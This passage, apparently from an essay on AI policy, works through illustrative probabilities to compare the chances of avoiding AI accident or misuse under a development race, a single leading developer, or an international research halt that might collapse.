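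Whether the benefits outweigh these costs depends mostly on how long a halt would last. In the earlier test, a race with a 20 percent chance of an accident and a 5 percent chance of misuse had a 76 percent chance of avoiding both. A leader with a 10 percent chance of each would have an 81 percent chance. Suppose 20 years of research under a halt would raise that chance to 95 percent, but a halt that collapsed sooner would lead to the same race. The halt would then give better odds than the leader if it had at least about a 26 percent chance of lasting.

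That assumes a collapse would leave people no worse off than if they had never tried a halt. They might be much worse off, because chips would have improved in the meantime and several countries could suddenly rush to use them. If a race after a collapse had only a 60 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the halt would need a 60 percent chance of lasting 20 years, so the risk of collapse could be no more than about 2.5 percent a year. Few arms control agreements between hostile powers have been that reliable.
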